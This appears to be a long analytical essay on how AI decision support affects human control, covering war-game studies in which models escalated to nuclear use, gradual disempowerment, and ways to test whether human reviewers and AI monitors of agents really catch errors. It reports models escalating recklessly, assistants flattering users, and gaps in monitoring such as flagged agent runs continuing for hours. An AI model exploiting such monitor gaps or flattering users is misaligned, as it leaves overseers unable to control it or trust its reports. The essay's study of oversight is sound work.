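Most war-game experiments with language models have put the model in the leader's place. Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues (2024) had AI agents run eight invented countries over 14 simulated days, with actions that ranged from negotiation to nuclear attack. All five models they tested escalated conflicts in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases the agents used nuclear weapons.

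Kenneth Payne of King's College London (2026) ran 21 simulated nuclear crises with three newer models: GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. In 95% of the games, at least one model used a tactical nuclear weapon, and no model chose to give in. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in open-ended games but escalated sharply when there was a deadline. This difference is relevant to the worry about pace, but 21 games between three models are limited evidence.

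These experiments provide little evidence about leaders who consult AI. AI Frontiers objects that such games simulate a language model deciding whether to launch nuclear weapons, which governments won't allow. The models may also have responded to the crisis as if it were a story in which something dramatic should happen. A president might find a model's argument for a nuclear strike absurd.

Max Lamparth and colleagues (2024) had teams drawn from 214 national security experts play through a fictional crisis between the US and China, and had language models simulate teams in the same crisis. Their overall choices were fairly similar, but the models could be more aggressive, and the players they simulated hardly disagreed with each other. That is a reason not to replace a staff that argues with simulated advisers. The experts didn't have an AI adviser, though, so the study can't show whether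 they would have deferred to one.

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn (2024) came closer to testing deference. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, then showed them advice from a human analyst or an AI system and let them change their answers. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little were the most likely to rely on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among people with more experience. This suggests that a short training course could make an officer more deferential than no training.

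These participants were members of the public, and nobody's life depended on their answers. A better experiment would give experienced commanders some wrong recommendations during a realistic simulated crisis and count how many they caught with different amounts of time available. The commanders would still know that nobody was going to die. Heads of state have faced so few real nuclear crises that there is no record to compare the results with.

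### Does military AI need more human judgement?

In *Promise or peril?*, a study published by the Carnegie Endowment, McCauley (2026) argues that AI decision support could fundamentally change how people weigh violence, and with it the thresholds for using force. A leader who would have rejected a raid as too risky might approve it if software produced a detailed plan and a low casualty estimate.

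In *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023), Lindsay expects less to change. He divides a decision into data, prediction, judgement and action, and argues that as AI makes prediction easier, data and judgement become more valuable. A forecast may give the chance of rain, but whether to take an umbrella depends on how much someone minds getting wet. AI works best when goals are clear, examples plentiful and the environment stable. Lindsay examines eight such conditions and finds that most are very hard to meet in war, where the enemy also has strong reason to spoil the data. He concludes that AI will make armed forces "more reliant on people, not less".

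Minab supports the claim about data, because the targeting process went wrong where people had failed to update a record. But an army that needs more judgement won't necessarily pay for it. The Pentagon had cut its civilian-protection staff even though it could now hit far more targets. Markets supply more of something when customers want it and will pay, but the people who most needed someone to check the target in Minab were Iranian children, who had no say in the Pentagon's budget.

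Lindsay also predicted that quick tactical victories with AI would tend to produce longer political conflicts in which civilians suffer more. The Iran war fits that prediction so far, but several long American wars from before Maven followed the same pattern. He also said that war at machine speed will always be ten years away, which already looks doubtful now that one system can find a target, plan the attack and draw up the next target list within minutes.

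In 2026, he still maintained that "commanders still command". That seems right for the most senior commanders, since people chose to start the war, set its pace and cut the staff who might have slowed it down. It is less convincing for an officer with 1,000 targets to approve. AI may increase a president's real authority over the armed forces. If 20 people can do the work of 2,000, the president needs far fewer subordinates to carry out an order, and fewer people are in a position to object.

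## Could people lose control while still holding every office?

A president who needs fewer people to carry out her orders may gain real authority, at least at first. But if she relies on software to tell her which orders make sense, and the legislators, judges and executives who might have restrained her do the same, they may all keep their offices while deciding very little. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that this could happen across a whole society and become permanent. They use the term "gradual disempowerment" to mean that people lose influence over society as AI replaces them in many small steps, without anyone seizing power. They class this as an existential catastrophe, meaning one that destroys humanity's long-term potential.

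Their argument starts from an explanation of why institutions serve people at all. People steer institutions openly by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. Institutions also need people to do the work, so a government that treats its population too badly runs short of taxpayers, soldiers and clerks. AI could remove this second restraint without disobeying anybody. The argument has five main steps:

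1. AI becomes a cheaper or better decision-maker than people.
2. Competition punishes organisations that keep people in the process.
3. Institutions stop needing human participation, and so lose a reason to serve human interests.
4. Losses of influence in the economy, culture and the state make each other worse.
5. The change becomes effectively irreversible.

The evidence is much better for the first step than for the last three.

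### What would count as losing control?

In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (2024), the Oxford philosopher Adam Bales distinguishes three kinds of disempowerment. Domination means that AI systems have illegitimate power over people. Bales includes "illegitimate" because a basketball coach also has power over her players, but she doesn't disempower them if they agreed to it and she uses it for their good. Incapacitation means that people lose the ability to build decent lives, for instance because they can't get food or shelter. Disenfranchisement means that humanity loses its influence over the decisions that shape civilisation.

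Bales was writing about AI systems that actively seize power, and he set aside gradual loss of control. His categories are still useful here, because everyone in a society of proxies could be disenfranchised yet well fed and free to live as they liked. Kulveit and colleagues call something close to this "relative" disempowerment, in which people's share of influence shrinks even though they may grow richer. In "absolute" disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that no longer caters for them.

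A comfortable loss of control is less obviously a catastrophe. 80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment*, a guide from a careers advice organisation, accepts that some versions could look like a utopia run by benevolent AI. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people would still have lost the ability to direct resources towards goals they chose themselves. This objection relies on the same value judgement as Kissinger's argument, but applies it to everyone instead of to leaders.

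The loss would also have to be permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes how much influence people have at a given time from the chance that they have lost it for good. If a government let AI run every ministry and its officials could take the work back within a week, they would have little influence that week, but this would not be a catastrophe.

### When does competition punish human decisions?

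The first step is already true of some decisions, since AI alone did better than people alone on decision tasks in *AutoAnalysis*, the follow-up to Vaccaro and colleagues' original study. Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, points out that organisations also have reason to hand over tasks that AI does less well, if it does them more cheaply or faster. They can compare prices even when the standard for a good decision is too unclear to show whether AI or a person decides better.

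Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that insist on strict human oversight to lose to companies that don't. A company can copy a trained AI system for the cost of the computing power, run it all night and pay no minimum wage or social security contributions. 80,000 Hours imagines a future in which the first firms to adopt AI succeed, so their competitors copy them. Years later in this scenario, a board tries to overrule its AI systems, and the share price collapses because the AI had the better strategy.

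Competition penalises firms for keeping human checks mainly when somebody else bears the cost of the mistakes. Suppose a lender pays staff £20 to review each of 10,000 automated loan decisions a year, or £200,000. The reviewers catch 50 mistakes that would have cost the lender £3,000 each, or £150,000. A rival that skips the reviews is £50,000 better off. But if courts award enough compensation to raise the cost of each mistake to £5,000, the reviews save £250,000, and the lender that keeps them is £50,000 better off than its rival.

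Courts, customers and voters have at times given organisations reason to rely less on automated systems. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal made Air Canada compensate a passenger after its chatbot gave him wrong information about bereavement fares. The payments company Klarna had boasted that its AI assistant did the work of 700 agents, but it began hiring people for customer service again in 2025 after its chief executive admitted that cutting costs had lowered quality. In 2020, when the pandemic stopped school exams in England, the exam regulator used an algorithm that lowered almost 40% of the grades teachers had proposed for A-levels, the exams that decide university places. Pupils protested, and the government went back to the teachers' grades within days.

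These cases show that deploying AI carelessly can be expensive, but they are weaker evidence that people will keep paying for human decisions. Air Canada could have responded with a better chatbot, and Klarna kept its AI assistant. The pupils objected largely to unfair results, so they might have accepted an algorithm that graded them well. In the lender's case, once the software makes only 20 mistakes a year instead of 50, the reviews cost more than they save, even at £5,000 per mistake. People will keep paying for human decisions only if they value human involvement for its own sake. Chess spectators do when they watch players whom any good program could beat, but few borrowers feel that way about a loan officer.

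The pressure to delegate decisions to AI is strongest between rival states, because no court can hold an army liable for all its mistakes. A country that requires human review at home can't impose the same delay on an enemy. Kulveit and colleagues therefore expect rules that limit AI's influence to be mostly "stopgaps" that will weaken as the benefits of breaking them grow.

An organisation could also hand over its decisions without dismissing anybody, so employment figures would not reveal the change. *Who's in Charge?*, the study of 1.5 million conversations with Claude, argues that people will probably face competition first from teams of humans and AI, and only later from AI working alone. If teams are fastest when their human members approve whatever they see, competition will favour proxies over people who check the AI's work.

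### What happens when institutions no longer need people?

Labour receives about 60% of US national income, and consumers account for about 70% of US spending, according to *Gradual Disempowerment*. Most of the economy's output is therefore made by people and sold to people who pay for it with their wages. If AI did nearly all the work, most households would lose the influence their wages give them over what companies produce.

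*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critique on an online forum, argues that people would still receive the profits because they own the companies and the computers, and that governments could tax any income AI systems earned for themselves. This would concentrate wealth in few hands but would not disempower everyone.

That is a good reply to the claim that people would become poor, at least for those who own shares or can vote for redistribution, but a weaker reply to the claim that they would lose control. Shareholders already have little real authority, and an investor has even less if an AI system chooses her shares and votes for her at company meetings. She has a weaker position than an owner who works in the business, but a much better one than someone with nothing to sell, because she can still sell her shares and spend the money.

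Kulveit and colleagues compare a future state funded by taxes on AI to "rentier" states funded by oil. A government that doesn't need to tax its citizens has less reason to listen to them. AI could also replace police and soldiers, who have sometimes refused to fire on crowds. Legislators might still vote, but they would ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing law means.

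The evidence on oil is mixed. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) followed countries over long periods and found that growing oil wealth did not generally make them less democratic. Jørgen Andersen and Michael Ross replied in 2014 that the harm appeared only after the 1970s, when governments took over much of the oil income that foreign companies had previously kept. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so strong institutions can apparently survive when a government doesn't depend on its people for money. But every state so far, including Norway, has needed people to teach, police and run its ministries, so the comparison with oil can't settle what would happen in a state that didn't need them.

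A similar argument applies to culture. Ideologies that ruin their followers have tended to die out with them, but AI systems could keep spreading these ideologies without any followers. The forum critique's counterargument is that people would still choose what to read and watch, and would copy those whose choices seemed to be going well. This protects them only if they can tell who is doing well, which is harder if AI also supplies most of what they know about each other.

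### Do the losses reinforce each other?

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the state may fail to protect people from the economy, and voters may fail to protect them from the state, because influence between these systems can harm people just as easily as it can protect them. For example, a company that earns more by replacing people can spend the money on lobbying for looser rules, which then let it replace more people.

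They also argue that preserving people's economic influence may make them more dependent on the state. Suppose AI takes most jobs and a government responds by taxing AI companies to pay everyone an income. Citizens can still buy things, but the government now supports them and no longer depends on their taxes. Those who protest against the government may be protesting against their only source of income.

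Their historical example is the tobacco industry, which used its profits for decades to influence governments and public attitudes. But the example also supports a more hopeful view. Scientists, courts and governments eventually turned against the industry, and smoking among American adults fell from about 42% in 1965 to under 12% in 2022. Public opinion and the law reinforced each other against smoking, though much too late for millions of smokers.

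In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) makes a general version of this criticism. He argues that gradual scenarios include the feedback that makes a problem worse but leave out the feedback that would slow it down, so society in them slides towards disaster "without meaningful opposition". People interpret what is happening to them, form movements and fight back, as the English pupils did in less than a week.

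Jedlička is somewhat unfair to *Gradual Disempowerment*, which does ask why people wouldn't notice and coordinate. It answers that AI could make resistance harder, for example by letting a state predict and prevent unrest, and it proposes ways to help people notice and coordinate. Jedlička is right that the paper doesn't estimate how strong either force would be. But his criticism is only partly reassuring, because he expects major social conflict over AI, which could do great harm even if it kept people in control.

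### Can people take control back?

People can take a decision back from an AI system only if somebody still knows how to make it. The best-known recent evidence comes from a study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) of colonoscopies at four Polish centres, which began using AI in late 2021 to spot adenomas, growths that can become cancer. The researchers compared colonoscopies that doctors did without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards.

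The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so inexperience can't explain the fall. But the study was observational, and something else may have changed between the two periods, such as the doctors' workload or the mix of patients. Procedures done with AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, which is also below the original rate without AI. Either the doctors had become so much less attentive that the AI couldn't make up for it, or the later patients had fewer adenomas to find. The study also didn't test whether the doctors recovered their skill after a period without AI, which matters most for judging whether the loss is irreversible.

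Stephen Casner and colleagues (2014) tested skills closer to judgement. They put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and switched off some of the automation. The pilots could still fly by hand fairly well, but they had more trouble keeping track of where they were, deciding what to do next and recognising that an instrument had failed. If other professions are similar, an official who has relied on AI for years might still be able to write a decision letter but have difficulty working out what the decision should be.

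Institutions can preserve skills if they are willing to pay for it. Airlines make pilots practise emergencies in simulators, and hospitals could schedule some procedures without AI. Kulveit and colleagues worry that employers will stop training people as soon as they expect machines to do the work. Hospitals kept training radiologists after the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that they should stop, and they still need radiologists today. This is only one case, but it shows that expecting automation doesn't always lead institutions to stop training people. Where training does stop, the damage could outlast any individual, as Hartzog and Silbey fear.

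Governments have withdrawn from automated systems before. Poland abolished its profiling of unemployed people after five years, and a court stopped Arkansas from using its care algorithm. Both systems were fairly simple, and human staff could still do the work. The Pentagon found it much harder to give up Claude during a war. In his 2025 paper, Bales lists reasons why a whole society might struggle to step back from relying on AI: groups that step back may lose to their rivals, elites may be benefiting, and people may have lost the skills to identify the cause of the trouble. He presents this as one plausible route to catastrophe, calls it speculative and offers no data on how hard stepping back would be.

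### How likely do experts think it is?

Nobody has produced a well-founded estimate of how likely gradual disempowerment is. Kulveit and colleagues give no estimate of their own, and 80,000 Hours is "very uncertain" about the likelihood of the various scenarios.

The International AI Safety Reports are the closest thing to an official assessment. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, chairs them, around 100 experts contribute, and some 30 governments and several international bodies nominate an advisory panel. The first full report, of January 2025, distinguished active from passive loss of control. In the active kind, AI systems work to undermine human control. In the passive kind, which closely matches the proxy concern, people hand important decisions to AI systems that are too opaque or fast to supervise, or trust the systems so much that they stop supervising them. The report concentrated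 on the active kind. It said that existing systems could not yet cause it and that experts disagreed widely about how likely it was in the next several years.

The February 2026 report again found that current systems lacked the necessary capabilities, but said they were improving in relevant ways, such as working for longer without help. A separate section on risks to human autonomy presented early evidence, including the Polish colonoscopy result, that relying on AI can weaken critical thinking and encourage automation bias. Neither report estimated how likely it is that many such effects would add up to a permanent loss of control.

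Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. One group's median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" was 5%. A different group considered only cases caused by people's inability to control advanced AI, and their median estimate was 10%. Those cases are a subset of the outcomes in the first question and can't be more likely, so the respondents were probably not working from precise estimates. Neither question separated a gradual loss from a sudden one, so the answers don't show how likely researchers think a gradual loss is.

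The terminology can also mislead. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) notes that neither Kulveit and colleagues nor Bales presents their scenarios as "loss of control", although they describe much the same thing. A forecaster who hears that phrase may think only of an AI system escaping its operators, and overlook ministries that willingly follow the system's advice.

Informed people's personal guesses about this risk differ widely. Kulveit and colleagues quote the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who in 2024 put a 50% chance on humanity gradually ceding control to AI in a way that leads to its extinction, with most of that probability falling between 2030 and 2040. The forum critique's guess is that, in a world that had solved the technical problem of making AI do what people intend, the disempowerment of all humans is about ten times less likely than either an extreme concentration of power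 or a catastrophe from AI with the wrong goals. This second guess gives only a relative likelihood, and it excludes technical failures that Critch may have included.

### Would a helpful AI warn its users?

According to the forum critique, leaders with truthful AI advisers would hear about the danger in time. It is hard to see, on this view, how the presidents of the US and China, or the heads of the main AI companies, could lose control while their own assistants were warning them that they were about to. The critique adds that these leaders are few enough to negotiate, and that their AI systems could help them reach and monitor an agreement.

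The same critique also gives one of the better replies, which is that customers may prefer assistants that flatter them and play down distant risks, and companies will sell what customers like. People who still want the truth can buy an assistant that tells it, but others dismiss their warnings as an attack. *Who's in Charge?* provides some support for this, since users tended to give higher ratings to conversations that might disempower them.

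A truthful warning may also fail to help. Suppose two rival governments each learn that leaving military planning to AI is dangerous for both, and that the other hasn't stopped. The US and the Soviet Union were in a similar position with nuclear weapons. Both knew the danger but kept building for decades before agreeing to large cuts from the late 1980s. Knowing about the shared danger made an agreement possible, but an agreement that slow would be of little use if people had by then lost the skills to plan without AI.

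The critique's stronger point is that gradual disempowerment is most convincing when a few owners and officials keep their power and everyone else loses theirs. Ministers, judges and generals could then all become proxies, while the people who controlled the AI systems held the real authority. Most of humanity would be no better off for that, but the remedy would be different, because limiting the owners' power would matter more than adding another human signature to each decision.

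People have always depended on experts and bureaucracies they couldn't understand, so other critics might say that none of this is new. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that human officials need food, wages and a tolerable society, and can leak a document or refuse an order. This has often failed to restrain governments, and ordinary officials have helped carry out some of history's worst crimes. But a government that relied only on AI might be able to ignore human needs altogether, which governments that relied on human officials could not do.

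The forum critique also questions whether handing over control would be bad at all, since people are selfish and often incompetent, and an AI system that really pursued their interests might govern better. Refusing could then be a grave mistake. Much depends on whether people can find out if they were wrong about the system. A government that let AI plan its flood defences could keep a small team of engineers to plan one river each year without it, and compare the results. But whenever the software did better, the team would look like a waste of money, and a finance minister looking for savings would have a good case for closing it.

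## How can real human control be told from nominal control?

A team that plans one river's defences without software would let a government find out whether its engineers can still do the work, but few institutions keep such a team. An auditor checking whether officials really control a system will usually start with the institution's existing records. The most obvious measure is the override rate, which is how often officials overrule the system. It is easy to calculate, and a rate close to zero looks suspicious, as it did in Poland. But an agency that judged its officers by this rate could reward the wrong ones.

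### Two officers with the same override rate

Suppose two benefits officers each receive the same 400 recommendations, of which 20 are wrong, and each overrides 20. The first officer looks for files that don't fit the recommendation. Eighteen of her overrides correct errors and two overturn correct recommendations. She also misses two errors, so four claimants get the wrong result. The second officer picks his 20 at random, like the worried officer described earlier, and on average 38 claimants get the wrong result. Both have an override rate of 5%, which is also the system's error rate.

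| Reviewer | Overrides | Errors caught | Right decisions overturned | Wrong results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Careful officer | 20 | 18 | 2 | 4 |
| Random officer | 20 | 1 | 19 | 38 |
| Officer who overrides only when certain | 5 | 5 | 0 | 15 |

The officer in the last row overrides a quarter as often as the random officer and does much better. As with the parole predictions, changes help only if more than half of them are correct, and the override rate does not measure how many are correct.

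Even the number of wrong results can mislead if some mistakes are worse than others. If a wrong refusal does five times as much harm as a wrong payment, an officer should overturn any refusal she thinks has more than a one in six chance of being wrong. Most of her overrides might then be mistakes, but claimants would still be better off. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) makes the general point that a high correction rate isn't necessarily good oversight. It recommends that auditors also look at the reasons for rejections, the time reviewers spend and individual cases.

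An override rate of zero is more informative. According to *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on using AI models to build and test software, an operator who never overrides a machine with a measured error rate above zero "is not reviewing, whatever the process document says". That is a fair description of an officer who reviews 400 files in a day and finds nothing wrong when 20 contain errors. But if the system is wrong only once in 1,000 cases, even a perfect reviewer with that workload would have nothing to override on about two days in three. She would have to review about 3,000 files, or seven and a half days' work, before having no overrides became surprising.

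### Planted errors and second decisions

The agency can tell the two officers apart only if it knows the right answer in at least some files. For example, it can attach wrong recommendations to old claims whose correct results it has established, put those claims in the officer's queue and count how many errors she catches. Pistillo and colleagues point out that US regulators already rely on such tests. Airport security staff see images of fictitious weapons on their X-ray screens, and clinical laboratories have to process samples with known but undisclosed results alongside those of real patients.

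One file with a planted error each day for 20 working days would be enough to tell these two officers apart, since the careful one would catch about 18 and the random one about one. It would not be enough to tell two fairly good officers apart, because someone who catches 18 out of 20 could plausibly have a long-run catch rate from about 68% to 99%. The agency also needs some files in which it knows the recommendation is right, because an officer who rejected everything would catch every planted error.

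The test must not harm anyone. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that testing a live approval step becomes an incident if the result can change the live system. A benefits office can test an officer on an old claim and have the software discard the decision. Planting a false target among real ones during a war is much harder, so an army would probably have to test its officers in exercises.

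Tests with planted errors probably also overstate how well reviewers normally perform. Pistillo and colleagues note that reviewers behave differently when they suspect a test. A good result applies only to the kinds of error planted, so reviewers who catch false data, as the hotline workers in Allegheny County did, may still miss faulty reasoning.

The bigger limitation of planted errors is that someone has to know the right answer, which makes them least useful for questions of judgement. This is no problem when the question is whether a claimant's income is above a threshold. But no agreed rule settles the case of the woman who moved in with her sick sister, so the agency cannot plant an error there without first taking a side.

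To answer those questions, a second officer can decide the cases again without seeing the recommendation or the first officer's decision. Checking the overrides first is quickest. At ten minutes per file, re-deciding one officer's 20 overrides would take three hours and 20 minutes. If the second officer got them right, she would agree with about 18 of the careful officer's overrides and one of the random officer's. Missed errors take longer to find because they are spread over 380 approvals. Re-deciding a random sample of 60 would take ten hours. If the sample contained no errors, the agency could be fairly confident that the approvals weren't the random officer's, since a sample of his would be error-free less than 5% of the time.

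In household cases, a disagreement doesn't prove that anyone made a mistake. People who decide the same case independently often differ, as the 208 federal judges did over sentences, so the agency needs a baseline. Suppose officers who decide unaided reach the same answer as the software 80% of the time, while officers who see its recommendation agree with it 98% of the time. If the cases are otherwise similar, the 18-point gap estimates the software's influence. That is good evidence about who is deciding, though it doesn't show whose answers are better.

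A stricter version would give two groups of officers the same old files with opposite recommendations, much as the trial with the 86% result set the agent's preference by coin toss. If both groups follow their recommendations, the officers are proxies in that kind of case, however long they spend on it.

Simpler indicators are less reliable. Cigna's 1.2 seconds per claim is too short for proper review, but an officer who keeps a file open for ten minutes may have spent most of that time on a phone call. An officer's confidence is also a poor guide. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a controlled study of 36 people overseeing a coding agent. Participants were confident even as they missed defects that gave no outward sign, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence that would have exposed the fault. The same paper cites Pan and colleagues' finding that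 74% of 86 AI systems in use depended mainly on human evaluation.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* also proposes testing reviewers without the machine, to find out whether they can still do the task, and having them practise it regularly. It treats planted errors as practice too. An officer whose software is almost always right may go weeks without finding a real error, and one planted error a day would give her a reason to keep looking.

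Finally, somebody should check what happened after each override. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the phrase "fictional human oversight" for arrangements that keep up the appearance of control while weakening it in practice. It recommends checking afterwards whether reviewers could actually change outcomes. If a supervisor later restores the software's decision, the override still counts towards the officer's override rate but makes no difference to the claimant.

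### Who can still outvote the software?

These tests examine one reviewer or one office at a time. Moon and Boudreaux (2026), two researchers at the American policy research organisation RAND, try to measure whether people in general can still shape collective decisions. Their model, set out in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, uses social choice theory, the study of how a group can combine its members' preferences into one decision. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) also applies this theory to AI, to work out how the public could collectively control a system throughout its development.

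In social choice theory, a coalition is decisive if its members can settle a choice by agreeing on it, whatever everyone else wants. A decisive coalition is minimal if losing any one member would end that power. Moon and Boudreaux propose measuring how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are and who belongs to them. They also describe three ways AI could reduce human agency. People may lose their places in the decision (human disenfranchisement), AI systems may gain places (AI enfranchisement), or AI systems may influence which options reach the people who decide (agenda control).

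A hypothetical committee can illustrate all three. Its five human members choose among ten options by majority vote, so any three who agree can win. There are ten possible groups of three members and 45 possible pairs of options to compare.

| Change to the committee | Minimal winning groups | Groups with only human members | Pairs of options the committee can compare |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 groups of three | 10 | 45 |
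| Two human seats disappear | 3 groups of two | 3 | 45 |
| AI systems take two of the five seats | 10 groups of three | 1 | 45 |
| AI shortlists two of the ten options | 10 groups of three | 10 | 1 |

Each change shows up in a different column, so an auditor who tracked only one number would miss some of them. When AI systems take two of the five seats, for example, the number and size of the winning groups stay the same, but the three people can win by themselves only if they all agree, while the two AI members need just one person to join them. If the AI members always voted together and the people voted by tossing coins, the AI members would be on the winning side seven times out of eight. Two copies of one model might well vote together more often than two people would, so counting seats could understate their power.

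Under agenda control, humans still cast every vote. The committee can choose freely between the two options it sees, but it never compares the other 44 possible pairs from the full list of ten. Even a shortlist of five would give it only ten of the 45 pairs. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux calls this the most subtle of the three pathways, since people wouldn't know about the options the AI had left out. The committee could test for it by occasionally having someone draw up a shortlist without the software and comparing the two lists.

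Moon and Boudreaux identify a formal end state in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for all choices. In the invented committee, that would happen if one AI member's vote settled everything. The end state threatens human control when that coalition contains no people, or when the agreement of any people in it is only a formality. Having a single minimal coalition isn't alarming by itself, since a human committee that can act only unanimously also has just one, made up of all its members.

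They recommend that policymakers consider requiring a minimum human presence in decisive coalitions for areas such as military operations and critical infrastructure. If the invented committee required at least two people in every decisive coalition, its two AI members could no longer win with the support of only one person. This would remove three of the ten minimal decisive coalitions.

The example assumes that someone can list the members, the options and the rule for combining votes. A committee has all of these, but many government decisions don't. An official's summary may influence a minister's speech, which changes what a department thinks it is allowed to propose, without any vote. Counting seats also measures only formal authority. If five people always followed the same AI adviser, the table would still show ten all-human groups. To measure real authority, an auditor would first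 need tests like the ones for the benefits officers, to find out whether those five ever decide differently from the adviser.

The model can describe a loss of control, but it isn't evidence that one is taking place. Boudreaux says he and Moon added AI members to modelled groups and examined the effect of small changes. In June 2026, RAND was still developing what it calls "agency audits", which would assess how each new AI model might affect human decision-making. Existing evaluations mostly test for other dangers, such as whether a model could help with a cyberattack.

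Boudreaux suggests watching three trends: how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have and how wide the AI's authority is. Trends are more useful than single figures, but a change in the override rate can still have more than one cause. Suppose software is wrong 5% of the time, and officers catch nine in ten of its errors and never overturn a correct decision. Their override rate is 4.5%. It would fall to 2% if the software improved until it was wrong only 2.2% of the time, or if the software stayed the same and the officers began to catch only four errors in ten. Only the second change should worry the agency, which could plant errors to find out which had happened.

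Moon and Boudreaux also want organisations to assess whether they could restore human decision-making. An office could switch off its software for a day, have staff decide claims without it, and record the backlog and the errors. Repeating this every year would provide some of the missing evidence on whether people can take back control.

### Inside the companies that build AI

AI companies are a hard test for any such measure, because their staff oversee huge numbers of AI agents, some of which help to develop the next models. Pistillo and colleagues, writing for the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, call the gradual delegation of this research to agents "handoff". They want a US government body to set a standard for reporting it and propose these measures:

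| Area | What a company would report |
|---|---|
| Detection | Share of planted flaws that get past both AI monitors and human reviewers |
| Speed | Time from an agent's action to a flag, from the flag to human review and from the review to a fix |
| Autonomy | Level of automation for each type of task, and any line of research in which AI leads every task |
| Resources | Computing power and other access that agents can use without human approval |
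| Reserved decisions | Decisions that only people may authorise |
| Human judgement | Share of planted flawed proposals that people reject |
| Breaches | Any reserved decision that an agent made anyway |

The detection measure covers the whole process because people see so little of it. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that AI monitors at Anthropic flag about 100,000 transcripts of agents' work each week for further automated review, and that about 50 of these reach a person. People therefore see about one in 2,000 of the flagged transcripts and, by Pistillo and colleagues' estimate, one in every million or two of all transcripts. Because software chose the 50, the reviewers could judge them all perfectly and still miss nearly everything that went wrong. A test would reveal this problem if it planted flaws throughout the agents' work rather than only among those 50.

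Apollo has run tests of this type on automated monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI. According to Pistillo and colleagues, nobody has yet run, or at least published, a comparable test of the human reviewers.

Anthropic also has a monitor that checks agents' actions before they take effect. In August 2026 it examined more than a billion decisions and blocked about one in 47,000. This is in effect a machine's override rate, and it has the same weakness as the officer's. Outsiders can't tell whether the rate is too low without knowing how many of the blocked actions were harmful and how many harmful ones got through.

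Speed matters because agents can continue working while people investigate. In one incident OpenAI disclosed, a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. A burst of incidents could cause much longer delays. If 5,000 flags needed human review and staff could handle only 50 a week, the backlog would take almost two years to clear. A company would presumably find more reviewers in an emergency, but they might not know the systems well enough to work quickly.

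In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development work as of August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. It used an autonomy scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from level 0, with no AI involvement, to level 5, where AI works with no human in the loop. "Leads" means level 4, where AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while people supervise, correct its course and approve the output. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, meaning that AI did at least large parts of it under close direction. None of the measured work was at level 5.

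Claude did much of the measuring itself. According to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology site IT之家, Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from internal records, including Slack messages, and sorted them into categories, 378 at the most detailed level. Claude investigated how people and AI carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model assigned the levels. The ratings might overstate Claude's part because the records describe what the agent did more fully than what a researcher thought about it, but they might also understate it. Having people independently rate a few hundred of the tasks would give some idea of the error.

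Anthropic says it will give independent evaluators access to its data, but outside access can still fall short. Pistillo and colleagues complain that in the most extensive independent assessment of AI research so far, most of the decisive evidence was redacted for readers.

At level 4 a person still approves the result, so the 26% isn't the share of decisions that Claude makes. The figure also doesn't show whether that person resembles the careful officer or the random one. Pistillo and colleagues overstate the finding in their summary, where they take the rise to 26% to mean that companies are increasingly handing over high-level decisions such as safety assessments. Later they call decision-making the least advanced part of handoff and say that people still control the most consequential approvals, which fits the definition of "leads" better.

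They are right that the average can hide lines of research that AI leads entirely. If Anthropic had 100 equal lines of research, Claude could lead 26% of the tasks in each one, or every task in 26 of them and none in the rest. The average would be 26% either way. In the first case people would still do much of the work in every line, but in the second there might be nobody who understands the work in those 26 lines well enough to question it. They therefore ask companies to report any line of research in which AI leads every task.

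### What the remedies cost

There are many proposals for improving human review but little proof that they work. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* finds only "directional support" for human approval steps, and no strong evidence. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) observes that most research on oversight is either conceptual or based on controlled studies of rather artificial checking tasks. An agency can therefore estimate a remedy's cost more easily than its benefit.

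A common proposal is for reviewers to record their own view before they see the machine's. Boudreaux does something similar when he uses AI because he worries that he will tend to accept whatever it gives him, though he admits he hasn't perfected the habit. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends the practice for formal reviews and suggests that institutions count how often the two views differ.

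The pathologists mentioned earlier made their own estimates before seeing the advice, and still sometimes abandoned a correct estimate for wrong advice. The study had no group that saw the advice first, so it can't show whether the order made any difference. Writing down an answer first may also make people reluctant to accept good advice that contradicts it.

The main drawback of having officers form a view before they see the recommendation is the time it takes. If this takes the benefits officer ten minutes per file, an agency that required it for all 400 daily files would need ten officers instead of one, and the software would serve as a second opinion without saving anyone any reading. Requiring it for a random 40 files a day would take about one extra officer. That seems worthwhile to find out how often the recommendation changes officers' minds and whether it improves their answers,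 even if the other 360 reviews don't get any better.

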